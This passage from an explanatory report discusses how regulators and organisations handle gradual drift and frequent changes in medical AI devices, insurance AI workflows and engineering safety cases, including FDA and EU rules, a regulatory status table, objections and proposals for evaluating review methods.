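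A company might plan to retrain a sepsis model every quarter and release the new version only if it is at least as sensitive as the originally authorised version when tested on the same patients. Comparing every version with the original keeps the baseline fixed. If the company wanted to add nurses' notes as a new input, it would probably have to apply for authorisation again.

Al-Horani and Tadesse point out that such plans suit bounded changes that a manufacturer foresees, and work less well for unpredictable drift in clinical practice. They suggest three levels of alarm, which lead to investigation, recalibration or a return to the previous version. Going back helps if an update caused the decline, but the previous version may be just as outdated if treatment guidelines have changed.

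European law puts more emphasis on monitoring after sale. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, manufacturers must collect and analyse data on a device throughout its life. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. They measure the increase against the rate they originally expected, so this is one of the few legal duties aimed directly at gradual failure.

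The EU's AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them, including their interactions with other AI systems where relevant. Mirto and colleagues distinguish these binding laws from guidance that only explains what regulators expect.

| Rule | Legally binding? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US law on predetermined change control plans | Yes, but a manufacturer can choose not to have a plan | In force |
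| FDA guidance on these plans | No | Final |
| FDA guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime | No | Draft |
| EU Medical Devices Regulation, monitoring after sale | Yes | In force |
| EU guidance on medical devices and AI | No | Published |
| EU AI Act, monitoring of high-risk systems | Yes, once it applies | Does not yet apply to AI in medical devices |
| UL 4600 | No, unless a law or contract requires it | Available as a voluntary standard |

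The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates, so providers need to check which date now applies to their system. The Act's high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not household claims, so the insurer would be adopting most of these practices voluntarily.

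### Objections

These practices can produce paperwork without insight. The Nimrod already had a safety case, and the official review, which Goff and Holroyd quote, called the safety case regime "ineffective and wasteful". Live indicators make it harder to write an argument and forget it. If engineers had claimed that leaks would stay below 20 a year, they would have seen the claim fail well before the annual count reached 40. But a team can choose thresholds it will never cross, so a reviewer should ask what result would make each claim false. Teams can also drop paperwork that does not help. After two pilots, Goff and Holroyd stopped scoring the frequency and consequences of each problem because the scores added little.

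Frequent changes are harder to review in AI workflows than in chemical plants, because a committee cannot discuss dozens of prompt changes a week. The insurer could rely on automatic tests for routine edits and reserve human review for new models, permissions and shared documents. However, the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. For example, a short instruction that Anthropic added to set word limits for Claude Code lowered a test score. The insurer should therefore also limit how many routine edits can accumulate before it tests the whole workflow again.

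Suppliers may make changes that the insurer can neither inspect nor refuse. The insurer can still choose fixed model versions where the provider offers them, negotiate notice periods, run test claims with known answers every day, and keep enough trained staff to handle claims by hand. These measures do not stop a provider from retiring a model. A customer that relies on a supplier's advice is also still responsible for checking it. Alaska Airlines extended its lubrication interval, and NTSB called the extension a direct cause of the excessive wear, even though the final interval was shorter than the one the manufacturer recommended.

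The evidence that these practices reduce accidents is weak. The creeping-change pilots uncovered real problems, but the people who ran them had also developed the method, and there were no comparison sites. Holroyd and colleagues report benefits such as better communication between departments, but these also come from a pilot. Major accidents are so rare that a plant might need decades to show an improvement.

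AI workflows could provide better evidence because their errors are more frequent and less dangerous to reproduce. A company could hide 20 known interaction faults in copies of a workflow and give teams the same number of hours to find them, some using FMEA and others STPA. It could also randomly assign routine changes to an ordinary or an extended review and count the faults that independent audits find later. Since changes can affect one another, it would have to run the two groups of changes in separate copies of the workflow.
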